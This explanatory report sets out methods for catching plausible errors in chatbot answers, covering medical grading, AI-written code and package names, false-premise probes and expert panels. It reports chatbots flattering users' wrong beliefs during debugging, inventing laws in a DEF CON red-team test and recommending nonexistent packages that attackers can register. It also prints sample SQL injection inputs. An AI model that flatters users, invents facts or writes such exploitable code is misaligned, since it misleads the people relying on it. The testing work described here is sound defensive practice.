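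When physicians disagree about an answer, the study's scoring method determines whether it counts as accurate. Shekar and colleagues gave 3 points for a "yes", 2 for a "maybe" and 1 for a "no", and counted a total of 10 or more from four physicians as high accuracy. An answer with three "yes" votes and one "no" therefore qualifies, although the paper says elsewhere that high-accuracy answers have no "no" votes. The physician who voted "no" may have been mistaken, or may have been the only one who knew about a rare drug interaction. To catch plausible errors, it is safer to ask the dissenter for a reason and check it than to let the majority decide.

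### When the system is more accurate than the grader

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

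These results weaken the assumption that a chatbot is wrong when a doctor disagrees with it. If the physicians had graded the system on the hard cases by comparing its diagnoses with their own, they would have given it at most 36%, apart from cases where both made the same mistake, and most of the "errors" they found would have been their own.

Giving doctors a better system does not automatically fix this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, who followed too much bad advice, these physicians seem to have made too little use of good advice.

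The Microsoft result does not show that patients can rely on a chatbot at home. The simulated cases supplied accurate findings whenever the system asked for them, but a patient can't order a scan or know which symptom to mention. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested also did well on their own, but did worse when people used them. Specialists might also have done better than generalists on many of the hard cases.

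For someone who has to count errors, a fallible grader sets a limit on what the count can show. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of answers, right and wrong ones alike. With a system whose true accuracy is s, the measured accuracy is

0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

If a grader misjudges 10% of answers, whether they are right or wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time, and a perfect one 90%. For the 95% system, the grader marks 14 of every 100 answers as wrong, but nine or ten of those are right. As the system improves, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the errors listed. If the grader instead shares the system's misconceptions, the measured accuracy is too high and the shared errors are missing from the list.

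Graders can avoid this problem by checking answers against something other than their own opinion. Difficult cases in medical journals usually come with a final diagnosis, often confirmed by a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness, and comparing an answer with that diagnosis takes much less skill than reaching it. Graders can similarly check a dose against the drug's official label. They can also write down what a safe answer must contain before reading the chatbot's, which makes them more likely to notice omissions and less likely to be swayed by a fluent answer, as the radiologists were by the false suggestions.

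Much everyday medical advice cannot be checked against a definitive test such as a biopsy. For example, whether a parent should have taken a feverish child to the doctor that night or waited until morning remains a matter of judgement, even after the child recovers.

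## Code errors: how to find faults in programs that run

A programmer can test a chatbot's code in seconds by running it, whereas a parent cannot safely test a chatbot's advice on a feverish child. If the chatbot has left out a bracket or used a command that doesn't exist, the program stops, usually with a message that gives the line number. Even an untrained user can see that something is wrong and paste the message back into the chat to get a correction.

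Running a program reveals only the faults that stop it or make its output visibly wrong. A program that gives the expected output can still let in an attacker, fail on a rare input, or depend on a software package whose name the chatbot made up.

### A query that works until someone types an apostrophe

Suppose a beginner who runs a school's website asks a chatbot for a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and the chatbot's function might assemble the command like this:

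`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

The beginner tests the function by entering Maria, aged 20, sees her appear in the table and moves on. A specialist notices that the function pastes whatever a visitor types into the database command. Only quotation marks separate the name from the instructions, so if a name contains a quotation mark, the database can read the text after it as an instruction. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual remedy is a *prepared statement*, which sends the command with blanks in it and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command.

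With Maria, both versions behave identically. Other names separate them (two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line):

| Name typed, with age 20 | Command pasted together | Prepared statement |
|---|---|---|
| `Maria` | Adds Maria, aged 20 | Adds Maria, aged 20 |
| `O'Brien` | Stops with an error | Adds O'Brien, aged 20 |
| `Maria', 99) -- x` | Adds Maria, aged 99 | Adds a student with a very odd name, aged 20 |

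The attack in the last row is harmless, but someone who can change an age this way may also be able to read or alter other records.

A user named O'Brien could trigger the fault by accident, and the beginner might then fix the wrong thing by forbidding apostrophes in names. O'Brien then cannot register, and the vulnerability remains because the function also pastes in the age. A visitor who enters `20), (7, 99` as an age adds a second, false student without typing an apostrophe.

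### The flood of answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers ran into plausible but wrong answers within a week of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In early December, Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programmers' questions and vote on each other's answers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. In its announcement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the site called them "substantially harmful" because too few were correct. In a passage quoted by Willison (2022), it explained that people had posted thousands of answers that looked good, often without being able or willing to check them. Somebody who knew the subject often had to read an answer closely to recognize that it was bad.

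Many of these volunteers were competent to judge the answers but didn't have enough time. If posting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes 15, each person who posts steadily keeps 15 volunteers busy. The ban began as a temporary one, but the July 2026 revision of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) is still titled "Generative AI (e.g., ChatGPT) is banned".

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured how often such answers were wrong. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and spent about 216 hours comparing its answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers and official documentation. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The share was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed, for which users would probably find the least help elsewhere.

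Only 2% of the errors in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately. Wrong logic accounted for 48% and wrong use of functions or libraries for 39%. Some of these errors also crash a program, but code with faulty logic often runs without an error message. In 54% of cases, ChatGPT had misunderstood a concept in the question. Code based on such a misunderstanding may run correctly but not solve the user's problem.

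Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow. All of them tested code from at least one answer, yet they failed to recognize 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs from the trained model.

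Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but a study of 12 people could easily miss one. The 52% figure is out of date because current models write working code far more often, though working code is not necessarily secure.

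### Confidence in insecure code

The student database comes from an experiment on this question. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

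On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection. The text of the paper reports 7% (1 of 14) for the people without it and describes the difference as significant. But a table in the same paper lists 21% (3 of 14), which would mean the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3), so the 36% is safer to cite than the comparison.

People with the assistant produced secure code less often than those without it on four of the five tasks. On a task about restricting access to files, 12% of them succeeded, compared with 29% of those without it. When the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Yet on every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure.

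One participant's experience shows how running code can create this confidence. The assistant's code for signing messages stopped with an error because a line was missing. The participant worked out from the error message which library the code needed, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The code signed messages correctly but not securely, and unlike the missing line, the security flaw caused no error or test failure.

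Security experience seems to have made people more careful. On the database task, participants without a security background copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions, while those with one copied 7%.

The effect may depend on the programming language. Perry and colleagues got mixed results on their one task in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

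### When the chatbot agrees with a wrong diagnosis

A chatbot's answer about a suspected fault can depend on what the programmer already believes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two programs that trained machine-learning models. Both programs ran, but each contained four planted faults that made its model's predictions worse.

One program was supposed to pick out people with high incomes, but its data had ten low-income people for every high-income one. A model that labels everyone as low-income would be right 91% of the time but would never find anyone with a high income. A novice who looks only at accuracy might conclude that the program works well.

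Each student repaired one program with a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with the user's beliefs, and the other with a chatbot that had no such instruction. The students based about the same share of their questions to each chatbot on a misconception. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that had no such instruction and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement.

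The 24 participants rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 (71%) did not notice that one was more agreeable. One student spent several turns debugging irrelevant code that the agreeable chatbot had supplied, and later explained that "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The gap is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary chatbots. The researchers encouraged students to state their theories about the faults, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with. Another model that knew the solutions told both chatbots which of a student's beliefs were wrong, so the less agreeable one could correct them more easily than an ordinary chatbot could. A user can reduce the risk by describing what the program does and asking for several possible causes, without proposing one.

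### Packages that do not exist yet

Programs rely heavily on *packages*, ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Chatbots sometimes invent package names. Installation normally fails when the name is invented, which reveals the error. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who finds out which names chatbots invent can publish malicious software under one of them. The installation then succeeds, the program may run as expected, and the attacker's code runs on the user's computer.

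*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. The study had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and compared the recommended packages with lists from the two registries. Of the 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

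The attack depends on a chatbot inventing the same package name more than once. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back in all ten repeats for 43% of the prompts, and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking a chatbot the questions that programmers ask.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model from DeepSeek did no worse than the others. Much smaller open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one of them invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named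 (48%).

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' chatbots. Such attacks seem uncommon so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one registration contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

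### How AI-written code compares with human code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents write secure code when nobody asks for it. It turned each of 150 real security flaws into three tasks: writing a missing function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the program should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

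The six agents produced working programs for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with programs that were both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. So at most about a third of any agent's working programs were secure. A user who checked only that a program did its job would have accepted the insecure ones too.

The researchers chose places where a security flaw had already occurred, and favoured difficult ones, so these results do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written programs are insecure. The original code had failed the same security test, so the benchmark cannot show whether AI agents make such mistakes more often than people do.

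*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written functions from public projects with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The researchers used automatic scanners to search 787,562 pairs for faults. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more of the severe warnings, which mostly concern unsafe use of memory.

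The comparison favours the human authors in one respect, because their code had been developed over the life of a real project, whereas the models worked from a short description. But the AI versions were only about half as long, so they had fewer places for errors. A scanner's warning is also not proof that an attack would succeed. Still, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), which examined code that people had added to their projects, also found that the security differences between AI and human code depend on the programming language.

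Most of the models that Improta and colleagues compared with human programmers are now old. The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier code written for them had many faults. Scanners found security problems in about a third of the model's answers.

Published rates of security flaws vary so much mainly because researchers examine different code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found at least one weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Tests built around risky tasks produce higher rates than collections of ordinary files, many of which never handle passwords or untrusted input.

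Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical prompts for the kind of office automation scripts that people without programming skills request. They found exploitable weaknesses in every script. They used another AI program, Claude Code, to review the scripts and had no human-written scripts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that these scripts are worse than what an office worker would otherwise use. It suggests that switching chatbots is a poor substitute for checking the code.

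### Checking the packages before the first run

The package check has to come first because just installing a package can run an attacker's code. The user looks up every package name in the official registry before installing anything. If the name is missing, the chatbot probably invented it, and the user should find out which real package does the job instead of asking the chatbot for a similar name.

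An attacker may have put the name in the registry, so a user who finds it there should also check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether the official documentation of a well-known project links to it. The user should check the spelling with particular care, because 54 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented were one character away from a real package.

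A lookup can also raise false alarms. Python code that begins with `import yaml` normally uses the PyYAML package, so a search for "yaml" may mislead the user. Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of the study, counting some real packages' import names as invented. Correcting it, along with some smaller errors, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### Tests written without looking at the code

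The next step is to test whether the program does what it is supposed to do. The tester writes down inputs and their correct results before reading the code, preferably without help from the chatbot that wrote the code. Otherwise the tests may repeat the chatbot's misunderstanding. Suppose a gym asks for a program that charges members once a month. For a member who joined on 31 January, a common way of adding a month in JavaScript gives 3 March, because February has no 31st. If the chatbot also writes the tests, it may record 3 March as the correct answer.

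Random inputs are an inefficient way to find such cases. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, the chance that it passes 100 random tests is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A 95% chance of finding the fault would take about 3,000 tests. A tester can check for month-end faults with only 12 tests, one for the last day of each month. Testers can also deliberately try empty fields, very long names, negative ages and names like O'Brien.

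Security tests need hostile inputs, such as the name that turned Maria's age into 99. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable version of a program and passed on the repaired one. Anyone can copy this precaution, which helps because a test that has never failed may be unable to detect the fault. Many of the existing tests they reviewed checked the program's text instead of attacking the program, and some would pass a program just because it contained the right comments.

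Tests cover only what the tester thought of. A login page can pass a long list of tests and still allow unlimited password attempts if nobody specified a limit.

### A security scan

A security scanner checks code against a large collection of known dangerous patterns, so it can find faults the tester has never heard of. Many scanners would flag the command that the school's website pasted together. A scan usually takes minutes and requires little expertise to start, but the user may need help telling serious warnings from harmless ones.

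The scanner has no information about what the program is supposed to forbid. For example, an online shop might show a customer her invoice, number 1041, at a web address ending in 1041. If she changes the number in the address to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice, the shop has a serious fault. The code may still use a prepared statement and contain no dangerous pattern, because the fault is a missing check that the invoice belongs to her. Wu and colleagues found that AI agents almost never secured programs against weaknesses that depended on an unstated rule. These weaknesses are also hard to find with a scanner.

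### Review by a specialist

The best way for a specialist to find missing protections is to ask, for example, who should be allowed to see an invoice, and then look for the line that enforces the rule. This is slow. The largest tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark replaced 4,120 lines of code on average. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, reading them would take about 14 hours, and an agent could write more in the meantime.

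It therefore makes sense to have the specialist focus on the code where a fault would do the most harm, such as code that accepts input from strangers, handles passwords or money, or controls who can see what. The specialist should read the code before the chatbot's explanation, because such explanations helped persuade participants in Kabir and colleagues' study to accept wrong answers.

Specialists also miss things and disagree. In the study by Perry and colleagues, two researchers independently rated how secure each participant's code was, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 depending on the task. They were judging short functions against a written standard for each task, while someone reviewing a whole website has much more code to read and no such standard. AI agents can help read the code but cannot yet replace the specialist, since none of the setups tested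 in *SecProbe* (2026) fully repaired more than 30% of the vulnerable programs it received.

When a specialist finds a fault, the programmer should add a test for it and run that test after every later change. According to *PRECEPT* (2026), an AI agent may repair a security flaw in one session and then, in a later one, write new code with the same kind of flaw, and this happens often. The school's website, for example, may lose its prepared statement when someone later asks a chatbot to add a field for the student's address.

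## How to design probes and expert reviews that expose hidden errors

A *known-answer probe* is a question whose right answer the tester has established before asking it. Programmers test code this way, by writing down the correct result before running it, and the method also works for facts and advice. The tester needs a reliable source for that one answer but no wider knowledge of the subject. Someone who can't cook can look up a food safety agency's instructions for kidney beans, note that the beans must be boiled, and then check whether a chatbot's slow cooker recipe includes that step.

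Testers can also reuse experts' existing answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated more than 6,000 political claims. Reusing ratings saves a lot of work, but these ratings are public, so they may be in a model's training text and raise its score above what it would get on new claims.

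NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, asks chatbots about claims it has already disproved. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's analysts record whether each reply refutes the claim, fails to answer or repeats the claim. Separating the last two is useful because only a repeated claim misleads the user. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in the company's latest quarterly results.

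Chatbots did better when NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six of them 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The two results need not conflict, because the failure rate on such probes depends heavily on which claims the tester picks and how the questions present them.

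### Questions about things that do not exist

A *false-premise probe* asks about something that does not exist, so the tester knows that any detailed answer is invented. This method produced the best single entry at DEF CON in 2024, where contestants had to find flaws in the open model OLMo that its documentation did not disclose. In a blog post for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the winner describes first trying to get the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked well, but the winner had to read every reply closely to confirm that it was wrong.

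The winner then switched to laws that do not exist. One prompt came from a supposed lawyer with a case about food trucks in Nevada, who wanted a summary of "The AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo identified it as H.B. 535 and explained that it set standards for AI in food handling. The winner could tell that this was a fabrication without knowing any Nevada law. (A Nevada lawyer might also have noticed the number. The state's lower chamber is called the Assembly, so its bills start with A.B.)

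Such probes take little effort to produce. When the judges asked for 20 prompts instead of eight, the winner reached that number mostly by swapping in other invented documents. The entry led to a warning in OLMo's documentation that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

The tester still has to make sure the invented thing does not exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names and terms by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they checked a subset with a web search, 4.6% still seemed to exist. A tester with 20 probes can search for each name by hand, including other spellings, and drop any that produce a match.

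The wording of the question matters as much as the name. The table shows how often two of the models in Jung and Gonen's tests answered questions about invented terms as if the terms were real.

| Question about an invented term | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6% | 4% |
| When did it originate? | 14% | 55% |
| Where was it discovered? | 27% | 73% |
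| What does it mean? | 42% | 55% |

Asking whether a thing exists therefore makes a model look much safer than it is for a user who assumes the thing exists. The false detail should also matter to the task. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it to produce an answer, but not when it was irrelevant. The food truck question met both conditions because it assumed the bill existed and asked the model to work with it. Even so, a similar probe might be too easy today. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models handle simple false premises easily, so testers need subtler ones.

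Testers should use the same product as the public. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly, probably because the search finds nothing. Many testers send their questions through a developer's programming interface instead of the app. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, points out that these testers can't tell which version of the model people are using in the app.

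A chatbot that refused every unusual question would pass all these probes and be useless, so the tester should also ask about obscure things that are real. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) did this with a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. The model confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, so it was not overcautious in general.

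Graders have to read each reply to the end, even if it starts by denying that the subject it was asked about exists. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that had correctly abstained and found false statements about related subjects in 11 of them.

### What false-premise probes miss

Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates on invented things and on rare real things were strongly correlated (0.78). Probes about invented things can therefore help predict how readily a model will answer a question about an obscure disease, but they cannot predict whether the answer will be right or reveal a misstatement about a real law.

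The probes also don't show how a chatbot handles ordinary questions that aren't meant to trick it, such as a tenant's question about her deposit. If 1% of users' questions presume something that does not exist, and the chatbot falls for 69% of those, they add only about 0.7 percentage points to its overall error rate. Errors on the other 99% could be far more common or far rarer than these.

Known-answer probes can test a chatbot on real laws and diseases, but they check only the points the tester thought of. A chatbot can also get all of those points right and still mislead. Jordaan describes a Norwegian test of nine models on conspiracy theories about the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011. The models generally got the facts right and rejected the violence, but then made the ideology behind it sound respectable.

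### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question can expose errors even when the tester does not know the answer. DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong. The tester should start a new chat each time so that the chatbot can't copy its earlier answers.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes repeating a question from rewording it. Rewording can show whether the chatbot is just agreeing with the user. A tester might ask in one chat, "My landlord can charge me for repainting, can't he?" and in another, "My landlord can't charge me for repainting, can he?" If the chatbot agrees both times, at least one answer is wrong.

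Pandey and colleagues made their small model abstain whenever its repeated answers to a question disagreed. This cut its confident fabrications from 75% to 3% and raised the accuracy of the answers it did give from 43% to 83%. But about one in six of those answers was still wrong, even though the repeated answers agreed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times and separated the errors that varied from those that were repeated every time. A standard consistency check distinguished varying errors from right answers well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for repeated errors its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so consistency checks may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

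Different answers to a repeated question are good evidence of an error, but matching answers are only weak evidence that the chatbot is right, because they all come from the same model. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, five attempts will all produce it about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Tan and colleagues suggest that some repeated errors come from misconceptions common in the training text. For example, a chatbot that learned from many bean recipes without a boiling step may leave the step out every time.

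Testers can catch errors that a chatbot repeats consistently by comparing its answers with a known correct one. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and compared the replies with answers they had written themselves. They found some inconsistency, but they also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, mistakes that a chatbot could make every day without contradicting itself.

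### How to run an expert panel

Finding errors that no tester anticipated requires qualified people to read answers to real questions. An *expert panel* is a group of such people who grade a sample of answers by a common written standard.

The organizer first draws a random sample of real questions within each subject and level of stakes, and removes anything that identifies the people who asked. A purely random sample might contain very few questions about drug doses, so the organizer should include more of them and correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose medical and legal questions make up 10% of use but half of the sample. If the panel finds errors in 12% of the answers to those questions and 4% of the others, the error rate in the sample is 8%. The estimated rate in actual use is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.8%.

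The organizer then sends each answer to graders who know its subject. A tenant's question about a deposit in Ohio needs a grader who knows Ohio housing law, because a tax lawyer could accept the same plausible error as the tenant. The organizer also hides which chatbot wrote each answer, since knowing the source can change the grade. This may have happened with the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study.

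Graders should cite a source for every verdict, such as a statute or a drug's official label. This is most important when they judge an answer to be right. A grader who relies on memory may accept a plausible error, but one who has to look up the source has a good chance of noticing that it doesn't support the answer. Graders also need a "don't know" option, or they will guess.

Two people grade each answer separately, then discuss their differences. The organizer reports how often they agreed before the discussion, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa. Two graders can still share a misconception, so it helps to plant some errors in the answers and count how many they catch.

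### How journalists graded answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest panels of this kind, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions drawn from audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

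Journalists graded each chatbot answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a point of view that the source did not express) and context. They rated each criterion as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video instructions with examples, and they judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it.

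| | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Readers can easily mistake the 45% of answers with significant issues for the share that were wrong, but the 20% with accuracy issues comes closer. The distinction also matters when comparing chatbots. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, mainly because it handled sources badly. All four had accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

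Local knowledge exposed some of the errors. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Few people outside the country would have had reason to doubt the claim. Gemini rejected a true premise when Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film, although two astronauts had spent nine months in orbit instead of the planned eight days.

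The panel met most of the conditions above, but its methodology describes no double grading and gives no figure for agreement. Project teams checked the significant issues that journalists reported, which removed false alarms. This check could not catch plausible errors that journalists had accepted, so the 20% may be too low. Other features could have pushed the overall figure up. The prompts asked chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's reports where possible. Most users would not ask for this, and it gave the chatbots more chances to misuse a source. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences.

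The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, with 45 journalists and 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Between the two rounds, the share of chatbot answers the BBC evaluated that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Some of this improvement may be because the organizers had to choose the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which are difficult for chatbots.

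The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which describe models that developers have since replaced. Full Fact's project is the closest current equivalent, with 22 questions instead of 30 and plans for further reports over the next year.

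### How many answers to grade

Suppose a panel grades *n* answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If expert reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%, so a chatbot that gives a wrong answer to one question in 100 could still pass.

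| Answers graded, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the panel finds one error and about 6.3/n if it finds two. The bound applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. If 15 of the 300 clean answers concerned drug doses, the error rate for drug doses could still be as high as 18%.

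The rule also assumes that graders recognize every error. If they catch only a share c of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × c). The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study caught about 61% of the wrong answers. If a grader who catches 60% of errors finds none in 300 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.7%. Adding a second such grader who misses errors independently of the first raises the catch rate to 84% and lowers the bound to 1.2%.

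Finally, the answers must be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but a chatbot that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. If each question has m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers count as about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%. The BBC and EBU study had around 90 answers to each of its 30 questions, so it says much more about those questions than about news in general.

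### Dividing the work between a crowd and experts

Expert grading is expensive. Kabir and colleagues spent about 25 minutes on each programming answer. At that pace, two graders would need 250 hours for 300 answers, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% would take ten times as many answers and cost $250,000. An organizer with less money can have both graders read every answer on medicine and law, but have the second grader read only a random sample of the low-stakes answers.

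A crowd can do some of the work, as in a test of cultural bias in language models by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 308 people from seven countries took part online and flagged 3,104 replies. Trained annotators with a written guide accepted 1,887 of them (61%). The participants knew the stereotypes in their own countries, and the guide kept the grading consistent.

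To find plausible errors, it is better to have the crowd supply the questions and experts grade a random sample of the answers, not just those the crowd has flagged. Grading only flagged answers would repeat the weakness of the 2023 DEF CON event, where graders never saw the errors that contestants had believed. The crowd's questions are also more realistic. Tenants know what tenants ask, including the details they leave out and the legal terms they get wrong, while a housing lawyer who made up the questions would probably word them too well.

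Once the lawyer has settled an answer, the organizer can turn it into a known-answer probe. A volunteer with no legal training can ask every new model the same question and check whether the reply includes, for example, the deadline for claiming a deposit. Each probe remains useful until the law changes, so it needs a date and somebody responsible for reviewing it.

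## How to check answers with software and other AI models

Known-answer probes work only for questions that somebody has already settled. For new questions, a person who cannot judge the answer can use software to do part of the checking. How far they can trust the result depends on what the software compares the answer with, which may be a database, the rules of logic, a few web pages or only another model's output.

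### Looking up citations

A citation checker searches a text for anything that looks like a reference to a court decision, such as "576 US 644" (volume 576, page 644 of the U.S. Reports). It rewrites the reference in standard form ("576 U.S. 644") and looks it up in a database. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) describes such a tool from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the free database CourtListener. The tool takes about fifty pages of text at a time and compares the references with nearly ten million citations. It returns *Obergefell v. Hodges* for "576 US 644" and an error code for a reference that matches nothing.

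The checker can then compare the case name in the brief with the name of the decision it found, and search the decision for the cited page and the quoted words. Judging whether the decision supports the lawyer's point requires interpretation, so that step needs a language model.

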